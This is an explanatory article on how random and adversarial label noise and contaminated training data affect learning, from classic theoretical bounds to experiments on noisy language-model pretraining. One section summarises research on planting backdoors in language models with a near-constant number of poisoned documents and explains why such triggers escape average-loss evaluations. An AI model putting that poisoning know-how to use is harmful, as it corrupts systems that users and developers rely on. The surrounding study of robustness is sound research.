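They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. In the noisy version, each training label also had a 50% chance of being corrupted. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relationship was positive with clean labels, despite the misleading clue, and positive but weaker for networks that trained on noisy labels without fitting them all. Smaller networks trained on coloured MNIST digits showed the same reversal as the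 noise rate rose.

The cause seems to be memorisation. The features that determine the true label don't predict a wrong one, so a network must use irrelevant features to fit it, such as the colour of a few pixels. Sanyal and colleagues call these nuisance features. They cause little error on the source distribution, but a shift that changes them also changes the network's predictions.

Suppose a linear classifier gives each of 50 nuisance features a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 on average in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 50 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 on average, so an input with a score of 1 probably changes from positive to negative. If the individual shifts are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and no score exceeds 1 before the shift, then by the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues the chance of this change is at least 89%. With 25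 nuisance features, the lower limit is 12%.

More training data can reduce target accuracy when the labels are noisy. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, source accuracy rose with training set size at every noise rate, but target accuracy rose only when the labels were clean and fell when they were noisy. At the same noise rate, a larger training set has more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier used more nuisance features.

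The reversal requires both noise in training and a later shift in the features that the model used to memorise that noise. In the simulation, the reversal disappeared when the shift was nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights. A model that trains on a noisy corpus and then receives clean text from the same sources meets only the first condition. A user who brings a new kind of text adds the shift, and the noise rate alone then predicts the damage poorly.

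### What average accuracy hides

Misleading clues of this kind are common in real data, so it is surprising that so many benchmarks show a positive line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because many benchmarks don't include shifts in which a misleading clue stops working, so a model that relies on one loses no accuracy. If so, the line partly reflects which shifts researchers chose to test.

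Averaging can also hide the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used target sets for groups of similar examples that do not follow the line, and found them even where the full set does. In a chest X-ray case described in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high.

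Methods that predict target accuracy without labels have the same weakness. According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods fail when groups within the data differ in a strong misleading correlation. They did much better on groups without such a correlation. The ranking of models by agreement had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.92 with the true ranking within single categories of an image benchmark.

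Nearly all this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports results for two open language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct. Both solved 100% of a set of artificial reasoning tasks of the kind they had trained on. On new combinations of the same operations, LLaMA3-8B solved 8.52% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct solved 0.01%. Two models are too few to establish or refute a linear relation between source and target accuracy. But because the probit of 100% is infinite, a line fitted on the probit scale would have predicted perfect target accuracy for both.

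## Does it matter whether the noise is random or chosen to do harm?

Suppose 10% of a spam filter's training examples have the wrong label. If the mistakes are random, 90% of each kind of message is still labelled correctly, and with enough data the filter can learn the correct rule. Suppose instead that invoices make up a ninth of clean mail and that the noise consists entirely of mislabelled invoices. Correctly labelled invoices are then 90% × 1/9 = 10% of the training data, and mislabelled invoices are also 10%, so the correct label can't be determined from the data. The total variation (TV) distance between noisy and clean data is 0.1 in both cases.

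### Labels flipped at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied random label noise in binary classification. In their model, each input comes from the clean distribution, and its label is then flipped with probability η, independently of everything else. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. A search sometimes misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage.

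Take a rule that is wrong on a share d of inputs. It disagrees with the noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, so the learner can pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. At η = ½ the labels are as random as coin tosses, and every rule disagrees with about half of them.

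The contamination formula leads to the same conclusion. As derived earlier, for a noise rate α, (1 − α) times the excess risk is at most α times the trained model's gain on the noise. With two labels, a model that is right on a flipped example is wrong on the clean one, so its gain on the noise equals its excess risk on clean data. When α is below one half, the inequality can therefore hold only if the excess risk is zero, whereas the general bound allows an excess risk of up to 0.67 at α = 0.4.

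Random noise does make learning slower. A rule with error ε disagrees with the labels only ε(1 − 2η) more often than the correct rule, and the learner needs enough examples to detect that difference. For a class of N rules and a failure probability of δ, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an observed average strays from the true one) shows that

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η))²

examples are enough. With a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives:

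| Flip rate η | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 39,000 |
| 0.4 | 350,000 |
| 0.49 | 35 million |

Without noise, 336 examples would be enough, because the learner can discard any rule that makes a single mistake. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, although efficient methods exist for some classes of rules. Their theorem covers only mistakes in the labels. If a faulty connection also garbles the inputs, their distribution changes.

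### Ten classes and 80% wrong labels

With more than two classes, randomly chosen wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones without changing the best classifier's predictions. For example, suppose 80% of the images in a set of handwritten digits get a wrong label, spread evenly over the other nine digits. An image of a 3 then has the label "3" with probability 20% and each other label with probability 8.9%. The best classifier picks the most probable label, which is still "3", even though the total variation (TV) distance is 0.8 and both contamination bounds are vacuous.

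Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove this for any number of classes K. If a label has probability p for some input in the clean data, its probability in the noisy data is

α/(K − 1) + (1 − α − α/(K − 1)) × p

which is 0.089 + 0.111p in the example. Because this rises with p, the most probable label stays the most probable, even for a smudged digit that is a 4 with probability 60% and a 9 with probability 40% (the noisy figures are 15.6% and 13.3%). The ordering survives as long as α is below (K − 1)/K, or 0.9 for ten classes. A network that estimates the noisy probabilities ever more accurately as data accumulate therefore approaches the lowest possible error on clean data.

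This depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. If 80% of the 3s are labeled "4", 80% of the 4s are labeled "5" and so on, the TV is again 0.8, but the wrong label outnumbers the right one by four to one, so the classifier that does best on the noisy data misclassifies every clean image. The limit for this kind of noise is one half. Priebe and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and small photographs with both kinds of noise and found that accuracy held up well until the noise was close to the limit for its kind.

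Uneven flip rates are a milder problem. Suppose there are two labels, and random noise flips 30% of the positive labels but only 10% of the negative ones. An input with a 50% to 67% chance of being positive then has mostly negative labels in the noisy data. This can raise the error to at most twice the lowest achievable, according to a formula that Priebe and colleagues restate from earlier work. If the input always determines the correct label, there are no such borderline inputs, so the uneven rates do no harm.

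All of this concerns the error rate, but noise that leaves a model's top guess unchanged can still raise its log loss, the measure that language models train on. A model that minimises log loss on the ten-digit data learns to give the right digit a probability of 0.2, so its loss on a clean image is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. It picks the right digit every time, but training on clean labels would allow a loss of roughly zero.

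### Real networks with mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a convolutional network classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. A random label is right one time in ten, so in that training set, images of a given digit had the right label 10.9% of the time and each wrong label 9.9% of the time. With 10 random labels per clean one, a larger network reached 85% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, with 5 random labels per clean one, the network's top five guesses included the right class 70% of the time.

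The networks needed more clean data as the noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues explain that the training signals from random labels roughly cancel out, which leaves a small signal from the clean ones. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy held up even when some wrong labels were more common than others, and collapsed only when the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one.

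The effect of random labels also depended on the images they were attached to. Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled images from three sources to CIFAR-10. Images from CIFAR-10 itself reduced accuracy the most, and images from a similar dataset with other categories reduced it about half as much. Pictures of pure static, whose wrong labels don't conflict with any clean example, did not reduce accuracy at any noise level they tried.

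Later work limits what we can conclude from these results. Rolnick and colleagues describe diluting correct labels with an arbitrary amount of noise, but the theorem of Priebe and colleagues has a sharp limit at 90% wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues' experiments never crossed that limit, because some purely random labels are correct by chance, which keeps the correct label slightly more common than any other at any dilution. Their test images also came from the same distribution as the clean training images. Sanyal and colleagues, whose experiments appear in the previous section, found that networks that memorise wrong labels can do worse after a shift even when their accuracy on the original distribution is higher. Rolnick and colleagues also assume that nobody chose the wrong labels to do damage.

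### Wrong examples chosen by an adversary

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, drop that assumption. In their model, with probability η, an adversary supplies the next training example and may choose anything at all. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distributions and the current state of the learning algorithm. For nearly any class of rules, Kearns and Li prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless η is below ε/(1 + ε). Put the other way round, malicious noise at rate η forces an error of at least

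η/(1 − η)

in the worst case, however much data and computing time the learner has.

The invoices are enough for a simplified version of the proof. Let F be the rule under which invoices are spam and G the rule under which they aren't, and let the two agree about all other mail. If F is correct, the adversary supplies invoices labelled "not spam". If G is correct, the adversary supplies invoices labelled "spam". With η = 0.1, the training data are identical in the two cases: 10% are invoices labelled "spam", 10% are invoices labelled "not spam", and 80% are other messages with correct labels. A filter has to give invoices one label or the other, so under one of the rules it gets every invoice wrong. Its error is then a ninth, which is 0.1/0.9. (Kearns and Li count errors on positive and negative examples separately, so their own proof needs four kinds of example.)

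The same expression, α/(1 − α), appeared earlier as an upper limit on the excess risk of the model that best fits a mixture. Here it is a lower limit for every learning algorithm that outputs a fixed classifier, so in the worst case the contamination bound does not overstate the harm.

A filter that tosses a coin for each invoice halves its expected error to 5.6%. This agrees with *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, which shows that learners that randomise can tolerate a malicious noise rate of up to about 2ε/(1 + 2ε). The minimum error is still proportional to the noise rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on the error under both malicious noise and "nasty" noise, where the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt.

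Kearns and Li also show that if the class is finite and contains the correct rule, picking the rule with the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample keeps the error below ε whenever η is under ε/4. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can therefore push the average error to about 4% at most.

Randomness does not always protect the learner, either. Some algorithms learn only from positive examples, like a spam filter trained only on a spam folder. If ordinary messages sometimes land in that folder by chance, the filter has no folder of ordinary messages to compare it with. Kearns and Li prove that such algorithms can tolerate even random mistakes only at rates below ε/(1 + ε), assuming they are given only an upper limit on the noise rate.

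### When different clean distributions look the same

The argument about invoices extends to any quantity someone might want to learn from contaminated data. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, consider two possible clean distributions, P₁ and P₂. If the TV between them is at most α/(1 − α), there are noise distributions N₁ and N₂ for which

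(1 − α)P₁ + αN₁ = (1 − α)P₂ + αN₂

and no amount of data can reveal which clean distribution is the true one.

N₁ puts its probability on the outcomes where P₁ is smaller than P₂, in proportion to the shortfall, and N₂ does the same where P₂ is smaller than P₁. Both mixtures then give each outcome 1 − α times the larger of its two clean probabilities. Those larger probabilities add up to 1 + TV, so each mixture adds up to 1 exactly when the TV is α/(1 − α). If the two distributions are closer than that, less noise is enough.

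With 10% noise, the limit is 0.111. Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 61.1%. If added heads make up 10% of the first coin's data, the data are 55% heads (0.9 × 50% + 10%). If added tails make up 10% of the second coin's data, the data are also about 55% heads (0.9 × 61.1%).

The unavoidable harm is therefore, up to a constant factor, the largest difference in the quantity of interest between two such distributions. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.28 apart have a TV of 0.111, so no method of estimating the mean can guarantee an error below 0.14. How much more harm the same noise can do depends on the method. With unlimited data, the median achieves the 0.14 limit, because 10% contamination can push it no further than the 55.6th percentile of the clean data, which is 0.14 from the centre. The error of the ordinary average has no upper limit,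 because the noise may contain arbitrarily large values.

Further apart, clean distributions become distinguishable again. In a companion paper, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, give a test that works whenever the TV exceeds 2α. It takes the event whose probability differs most between P₁ and P₂, counts how often that event occurs in the data, and chooses the distribution whose prediction is closer. Noise can move the event's probability by at most α, which is less than half the difference. The two chances of a wrong choice, one for each clean distribution, add up to at most

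4 exp(−n(TV − 2α)²/2)

for n examples. With 10% noise, a TV of 0.3 and 2,000 examples, that is about 0.0002. The test doesn't require anyone to know the noise rate.

### Small on average, total on a rare input

These theorems limit the average error, but an adversary may not care about the average. If invoices were one message in a million instead of one in nine, two clean distributions that differed only in how they label invoices would be at most a millionth apart in TV. A noise rate of about one in a million would then be enough to make them indistinguishable. The filter could get every invoice wrong, even though its overall error would rise by at most a millionth.

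A local noise rate describes this better than α does. Among training examples with a particular input x, the share that comes from the noise is

αN(x) / ((1 − α)C(x) + αN(x))

where C(x) and N(x) are the probabilities of x in the clean data and in the noise. Under random label flips this share is α for every input. For the invoices in the first example it is one half. For an input that never occurs in clean data it is 1, however small α is.

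*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) makes the same distinction for deliberate attacks. Classic work on malicious noise considers an adversary who wants to raise the overall error rate, but an attacker may want errors on particular test inputs, such as one seller's fake reviews. Protecting particular inputs is harder, and a low average error does not guarantee it.

### Documents planted in a language model's training data

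Large language models train on web text that anyone can add to. Until recently, researchers mostly measured attacks on them by the percentage of the training corpus that an attacker controls. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would soon have to plant more than anyone could.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The behaviour was producing gibberish, which is harmless to study. Models of every size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the two smallest sizes also on half and on double that amount).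 At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor, and 100 were not. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the TV limit fell by a factor of more than 20 while the backdoor worked about equally well. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, success also depended on the number of planted examples, even as they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

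The contamination bound holds here, but it doesn't limit the harm on prompts that contain the trigger. At a noise rate of 0.00016% and a maximum loss of 15.4 nats, a model that fits its corpus as well as possible has an average rise in loss on clean text of at most about 0.000025 nats per token, which is too small to detect in an ordinary evaluation. Prompts with the trigger lie outside the clean support, where clean data don't determine the right answer and no bound can guarantee anything without further assumptions. The local noise rate there is 1. Adding clean text lowers the overall noise rate α but leaves the local rate unchanged, because none of the new text contains the trigger.

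This makes it plausible that the count matters more than the percentage, since the planted documents are the model's only evidence about what follows the trigger. The theory doesn't rule out a successful attack, but it doesn't predict one either, let alone the number 250. Clean text can also affect what a model learns about the trigger, even without containing it, because all the examples train the same weights. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

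Souly and colleagues list two main limits to their result. They studied only simple behaviours, and they didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines both issues and finds much weaker effects for a more complex behaviour. At its lower poisoning rates, 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. An even lower rate was enough to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' largest models, so the small constant number of poisoned documents probably isn't enough for every behaviour.

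The amount of clean data also matters more than the first results suggested. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), some clean data could strengthen a planted behaviour, but too much weakened it when there were few planted examples. A bound that depends only on the noise rate can't reproduce this pattern, because adding clean data to the same noisy examples always lowers the bound.

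*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) replaces the single worst-case bound with scaling exponents that differ between regimes. Its language-model experiments include a comparison of poisoned and clean models by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on clean text. Perplexity on clean text measures the general damage from noise well, but a backdoor can leave it almost unchanged because clean text doesn't contain the trigger.

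## How much does random text in a pretraining corpus cost a language model?

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text from a large general corpus. To measure how much random text in that corpus harms the model, researchers train one model on clean text and another on a mixture with a known noise rate α, then compare their losses on held-out clean text. The difference is an estimate of the excess risk, which the contamination bound limits to αB/(1 − α).

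### GPT-2 with up to 20% random tokens

Ru and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a filtered collection of about 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They added random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data.

The loss on clean text was about 0.2% higher with 5% noise than with none, and about 1% higher with 20% noise. For a loss of around 3 nats, these increases are about 0.006 and 0.03 nats. If B is 10.82 nats, the loss of uniform guessing, the bound allows increases of 0.57 and 2.7 nats. Training remained stable at every noise rate, and more training kept lowering the loss.

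Each of these models trained on about 197 billion tokens, so the clean model went through its corpus about 25 times. Adding 20% noise enlarges the corpus to 10 billion tokens, which reduces the number of passes to about 20. The model trained with noise therefore still saw all the clean text, only with fewer repetitions, which probably helped to keep the rise small.

Ru and colleagues also trained a version with 774 million parameters on 5% noise:

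| Training iterations | Loss without noise | Loss with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| 50,000 | 2.89 | 2.92 |
| 100,000 | 2.82 | 2.83 |

The loss again rises only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Because the losses are given to only two decimal places, we can't tell whether the larger or the smaller model was more sensitive to noise.

### Lower loss on other kinds of text

The models trained with random noise had *lower* losses than the clean model on text from Wikipedia and arXiv. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise may make a model more robust to unfamiliar text, and mention a similar result for images. This result is consistent with the contamination bound, which limits only the loss on the clean distribution, here OpenWebText.

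But they trained one model per noise rate and compared every noisy model with the same clean one. If that clean model happened to be slightly worse than usual on scientific papers, all the noisy models would look better by comparison.

Noise can help a model that is trained repeatedly on a small corpus. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on the same 75 million tokens, sometimes for 100 passes or more. Without noise, its held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.015 nats after 16 passes and then rose as the model memorised the text. When they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, the minimum fell to 3.841 nats.

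This is only a loose parallel to the GPT-2 result. The model with 150 million parameters was always trained to predict the original tokens, whereas the GPT-2 models were also trained to predict the noise. If the noise had mainly prevented memorisation, we would expect the GPT-2 models' loss on held-out OpenWebText to have fallen as well, but it rose.

### Did the noise harm later tasks?

Ru and colleagues warn that random noise may reduce accuracy on downstream tasks, meaning the tasks that people adapt a model to after pretraining. To test this, they froze each model and trained a small classifier, called a head, on its internal features. The four tasks were rating film reviews on a two-point and a five-point scale, judging the sentiment of customer reviews, and sorting newsgroup posts by topic. They tried a linear head and a small neural network. These are the average accuracies over the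 four tasks, recalculated from the individual scores:

| Noise in pretraining | Linear head | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% uniform | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% uniform | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% uniform | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Only the last model shows a clear drop in accuracy, and it was trained with a different kind of noise. Ru and colleagues drew its noise tokens from a normal distribution over the token numbers with a standard deviation of 500, so about 95% of them came from 2,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens. This model had a lower loss on clean text than the one with 5% uniform noise, but with a linear head it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the clean model.

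More than half of that drop comes from the five-point film ratings, where accuracy fell from 49.2% to 46.2%. With the small network as its head, the same model did as well as the clean one. Its features apparently still contained the necessary information, but a linear head couldn't use it as well.

The experiment gives no sign that uniform random text harms these tasks, even at 20%. It suggests that next-token loss imperfectly predicts how useful a model's features are. But since Ru and colleagues trained only one model with Gaussian noise, the drop could also be due to chance in that training run.

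### Replacing half the training sequences

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy for noise, but the models trained without the remedy provide a more precise measurement of the harm noise does. These models have 160 million parameters and were trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each training sequence of 2,048 tokens had probability α of being replaced entirely with tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,304. Every run took 10,000 steps and processed about 655 million tokens in total.

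The table shows the loss on clean text, averaged over three runs. The last column is αB/(1 − α), where B is ln 50,304, or 10.83 nats.

| Noise rate | Clean loss (nats) | Measured rise | Rise the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.627 | – | – |
| 10% | 3.659 | 0.032 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 0.092 | 4.64 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 0.191 | 10.83 |

When half the training sequences were random text, the loss rose by only about 5%, and the model typically gave the right token 83% as much probability as the model trained on clean data did. The bound on the rise in loss is 38 times the measured rise at 10% noise and 57 times at 50%. At 50% the bound is vacuous, since even a model worse than uniform guessing would satisfy it.

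The next-token loss has no maximum, so any value of B is an assumption. Setting B to 10.83 nats means assuming that the best clean model's average loss on the noise is at most 10.83 nats higher than the best noisy model's. A larger B would make the bound even looser.

The bound also compares the best possible models for the two distributions, while Guo and colleagues compared networks after a limited amount of training, so the rise they measured may partly reflect incomplete training, which the bound doesn't cover. The noise rate here is the fraction of sequences that are entirely random. If the same number of random tokens were scattered through the text, the bound would be vacuous even at a 10% noise rate.

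### Predicting the last word of a passage

Guo and colleagues also gave their models two standard tests. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, which requires understanding the wider context. The score is the perplexity on that word, so lower is better. In PIQA, the model chooses between two completions of a prompt, and random guessing scores 50%. They tested larger models too, with 1 billion parameters and 25,000 training steps, at noise rates up to 15%.

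| Parameters | Noise rate | LAMBADA perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0 | 405 | 60.5% |
| 160 million | 10% | 405 | 59.9% |
| 160 million | 30% | 489 | 59.6% |
| 160 million | 50% | 797 | 58.5% |
| 1 billion | 0 | 114 | 62.7% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 130 | 62.6% |
| 1 billion | 10% | 142 | 61.7% |
| 1 billion | 15% | 160 | 61.6% |

PIQA accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, and repeated runs of the same model often differed by half a point or more. The effect on LAMBADA was much larger. At 50% noise, the smaller model's loss on the last word rose by 0.68 nats, nearly doubling its perplexity, while its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.19 nats. At 15% noise, the larger model's loss on the last word rose by 0.34 nats.

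Average loss can understate how much noise harms a model's harder predictions. The average covers every token, including many that a weak model can predict from the previous few words, so a large drop in ability on a small share of tokens barely changes the average.

At 10% noise, the larger model's perplexity rose by a quarter, while the smaller model's didn't change. The larger model may be more sensitive to noise, but the smaller model's perplexity varied by about 45 between runs, enough to hide a moderate rise. All these models were weak by current standards because they had trained on only a few tokens per parameter.

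### Most of the cost is missing clean text

A run with a fixed number of steps includes less clean text when some of its sequences are noise. The measured rise therefore reflects both the harm done by the noise and the effect of having less clean text. Guo and colleagues repeated their smaller runs with 20,000 steps, which lets us separate the two effects.

At 50% noise, a run of 20,000 steps contains as much clean text as a run of 10,000 steps without noise:

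| Training data | Clean text, in steps | Clean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, no noise | 20,000 | 3.506 |
| 10,000 steps, no noise | 10,000 | 3.627 |
| 20,000 steps, 50% noise | 10,000 | 3.656 |

The noisy run's loss is 0.150 nats higher than that of a run with 20,000 clean steps. Halving the clean text without adding noise raises the loss by 0.121 nats, about 80% of that increase, which leaves 0.029 nats attributable to the noise itself.

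We can estimate the same split at lower noise rates by assuming that the loss falls evenly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps:

| Noise rate (20,000 steps) | Total rise | From missing clean text | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.121 | 0.029 |

Missing text accounts for about four-fifths of the rise in each case. This is probably a slight overestimate at 10% and 30%, since loss usually falls more slowly as training goes on.

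The remainder isn't a pure measure of harm either. In the run with 50% noise, a batch contained on average 16 clean sequences instead of 32, and the learning rate fell over 20,000 steps instead of 10,000. Either difference could raise or lower the loss by a few hundredths of a nat.

The GPT-2 experiment supports the same conclusion. When Ru and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of training on clean text, rather than equal total training, the gap between the noisy and clean models shrank further.

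The relevant figure depends on what the developer could do instead. A developer with plenty of clean text and a fixed computing budget could replace the noise with more clean text and lower the loss by the full 0.150 nats. If clean text is limited, the developer can only delete the noise, which would halve the computing time but lower the loss by only about 0.03 nats.

### What is a corrupted document worth?

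Random tokens inside a document might be expected to do more harm than separate sequences of noise, because they corrupt the context for the clean tokens around them. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, corrupted up to 50% of the documents in samples of C4 by swapping half the tokens in each for other tokens from the vocabulary. They trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses:

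loss ≈ 3.439 + 1,441.5 / (D^0.396 × Q^0.401)

Here D is the number of training tokens and Q is the share of documents left intact. Because the two exponents are almost equal, the loss depends almost entirely on D × Q, the amount of text in intact documents. Under this fit, corrupting a document raises the loss about as much as deleting it. The intact half of a corrupted document's tokens gave roughly no benefit, and the random half did roughly no further harm.

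Subramanyam and colleagues define the effective amount of data as whatever takes the place of D in the formula for clean data. Here that is D × Q^(0.401/0.396), which falls almost exactly in proportion to the data's quality, Q. They conclude from the small exponent on Q, however, that the effective amount falls more slowly than quality. That conclusion fits their translation experiments better, where the exponents were 0.250 for D and 0.173 for Q.

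The formula also implies that the increase in loss shrinks as the corpus grows. With half the documents corrupted, the loss rises by 0.31 nats at 100 million tokens, 0.13 at 1 billion and 0.05 at 10 billion. The contamination bound is the same in all three cases.

Zhang and colleagues also found that scattered noise raised the loss on clean tokens, in models with 540 million parameters trained at noise rates of 35% and 55%. They too kept the number of training steps fixed, so their noisy runs included less clean text. They criticise Ru and colleagues for testing only noise drawn from the full vocabulary, since noise drawn from a few tokens is more likely to make training fail altogether.

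### Adding junk without removing anything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) avoided the problem of missing text by adding junk to a fixed pool of 670 million tokens. The pool was unfiltered text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained models of several sizes for a wide range of step counts, so that a model with a noisier corpus could compensate by training longer.

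For one kind of junk text, Mohri and colleagues invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and joined them into documents. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with any amount of this text. The harm shrank as the models grew, and at larger sizes, adding random text equal to 20% of the pool even improved the results. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the random text either discouraged memorisation or slightly resembled real text, which also consists of short words separated by spaces.

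The other kind consisted of additional web pages with their words in random order. These shuffled pages also harmed the smallest model. But a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without them, for every amount except the largest, which was eight times the size of the original pool. The benefit appeared after about 11 billion training tokens, more than 16 times the size of the original pool.

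When the shuffled pages were twice the size of the pool, the noise rate was two-thirds. At that rate, the contamination bound allows the loss to rise by about 22 nats, but the loss on ordinary web pages fell. Shuffled pages still carry some information. A page that mentions both "France" and "Paris" connects the two words even when their order is random, and the shuffled pages were new to the model.

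The benefits took a lot of computing. One pass through a corpus with twice as much junk as ordinary text takes three times as long as one through the ordinary text alone. The noisier models also needed many passes to catch up. Mohri and colleagues therefore still expect filtering to matter when computing power is the limiting factor.

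## Why does random text do so much less harm than the bound allows?

The contamination bound comes from the mixture identity: a model's loss on the mixture is (1 − α) times its clean loss plus α times its noise loss. Training on the mixture therefore favours a higher clean loss only if this lowers the noise loss by enough to compensate. For the best models in a class,

rise in clean loss ≤ α/(1 − α) × fall in noise loss.

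The bound then replaces the fall in noise loss with B, the largest possible loss. In practice the noise loss can fall by less than B, and a model can lower it with only a very small increase in its loss on clean text.

### What there is to learn from noise

On uniform noise, no model can do better on average than the 10.83 nats of uniform guessing. A model trained only on clean text does worse, because it assigns higher probability to tokens that fit the preceding text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, compared with 704 for uniform guessing. Training a small set of added weights on random sequences reduced this to about 840 bits, even for sequences that weren't in the training data, because the added weights had learned the overall statistics of random tokens.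 In the runs with the most data, no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so there was no sign of memorisation.

If a clean model's loss on GPT-2-style noise exceeds the minimum by the same proportion, it is about 16.4 nats, and training on the noise can lower it by up to 5.6 nats. At 50% noise, the inequality then allows the clean loss to rise by 5.6 nats. That is half of what the contamination bound allows, but still about 30 times the 0.191 nats that Guo and colleagues measured. The inequality gives only the largest rise in clean loss that the lower loss on noise could offset, and the actual rise can be far smaller.

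### An ideal model pays once per document

Suppose the noise consists of whole documents, and a model of unlimited size has learned the mixture perfectly. The model then gives each clean document at least 1 − α times its probability under the clean distribution, the same inequality that limited the KL divergence earlier. Its loss on a whole clean document is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − α)) nats higher than that of a model that has learned the clean distribution perfectly. This holds for any kind of noise, even if the loss has no maximum. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses the same inequality for mixtures of any number of distributions. If the true distribution has weight w in the mixture, the total expected excess log loss is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is.

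At 50% noise, the limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats for the whole document. Over 2,048 tokens, that is about 0.0003 nats per token.

Random text does so little harm because the first few tokens are usually enough for the model to distinguish a clean document from noise. Suppose half the training documents are noise and one clean document in 50 starts with "The". Before the first token, clean text and noise are equally likely, so the model gives "The" only about half the probability that a model trained only on clean text would, which increases the loss on that token by 0.69 nats. But "The" is about 1,000 times as likely at the start of a clean document as at the start of a noise document. After "The", the model assigns noise a probability of only about 0.1%, so the loss on the second token barely increases.

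The same model's loss on a noise document is at most ln(1/α) nats above the minimum. It predicts both kinds of document almost as well as possible, so an ideal model hardly has to predict one kind worse in order to predict the other well.

The measured rise at 50% noise is more than 500 times this limit, so nearly all of it must come from finite data, limited capacity or imperfect training rather than from the mixing itself. Finite data probably matters most, since by the previous section's estimate about four-fifths of the rise comes from the noise displacing clean text.

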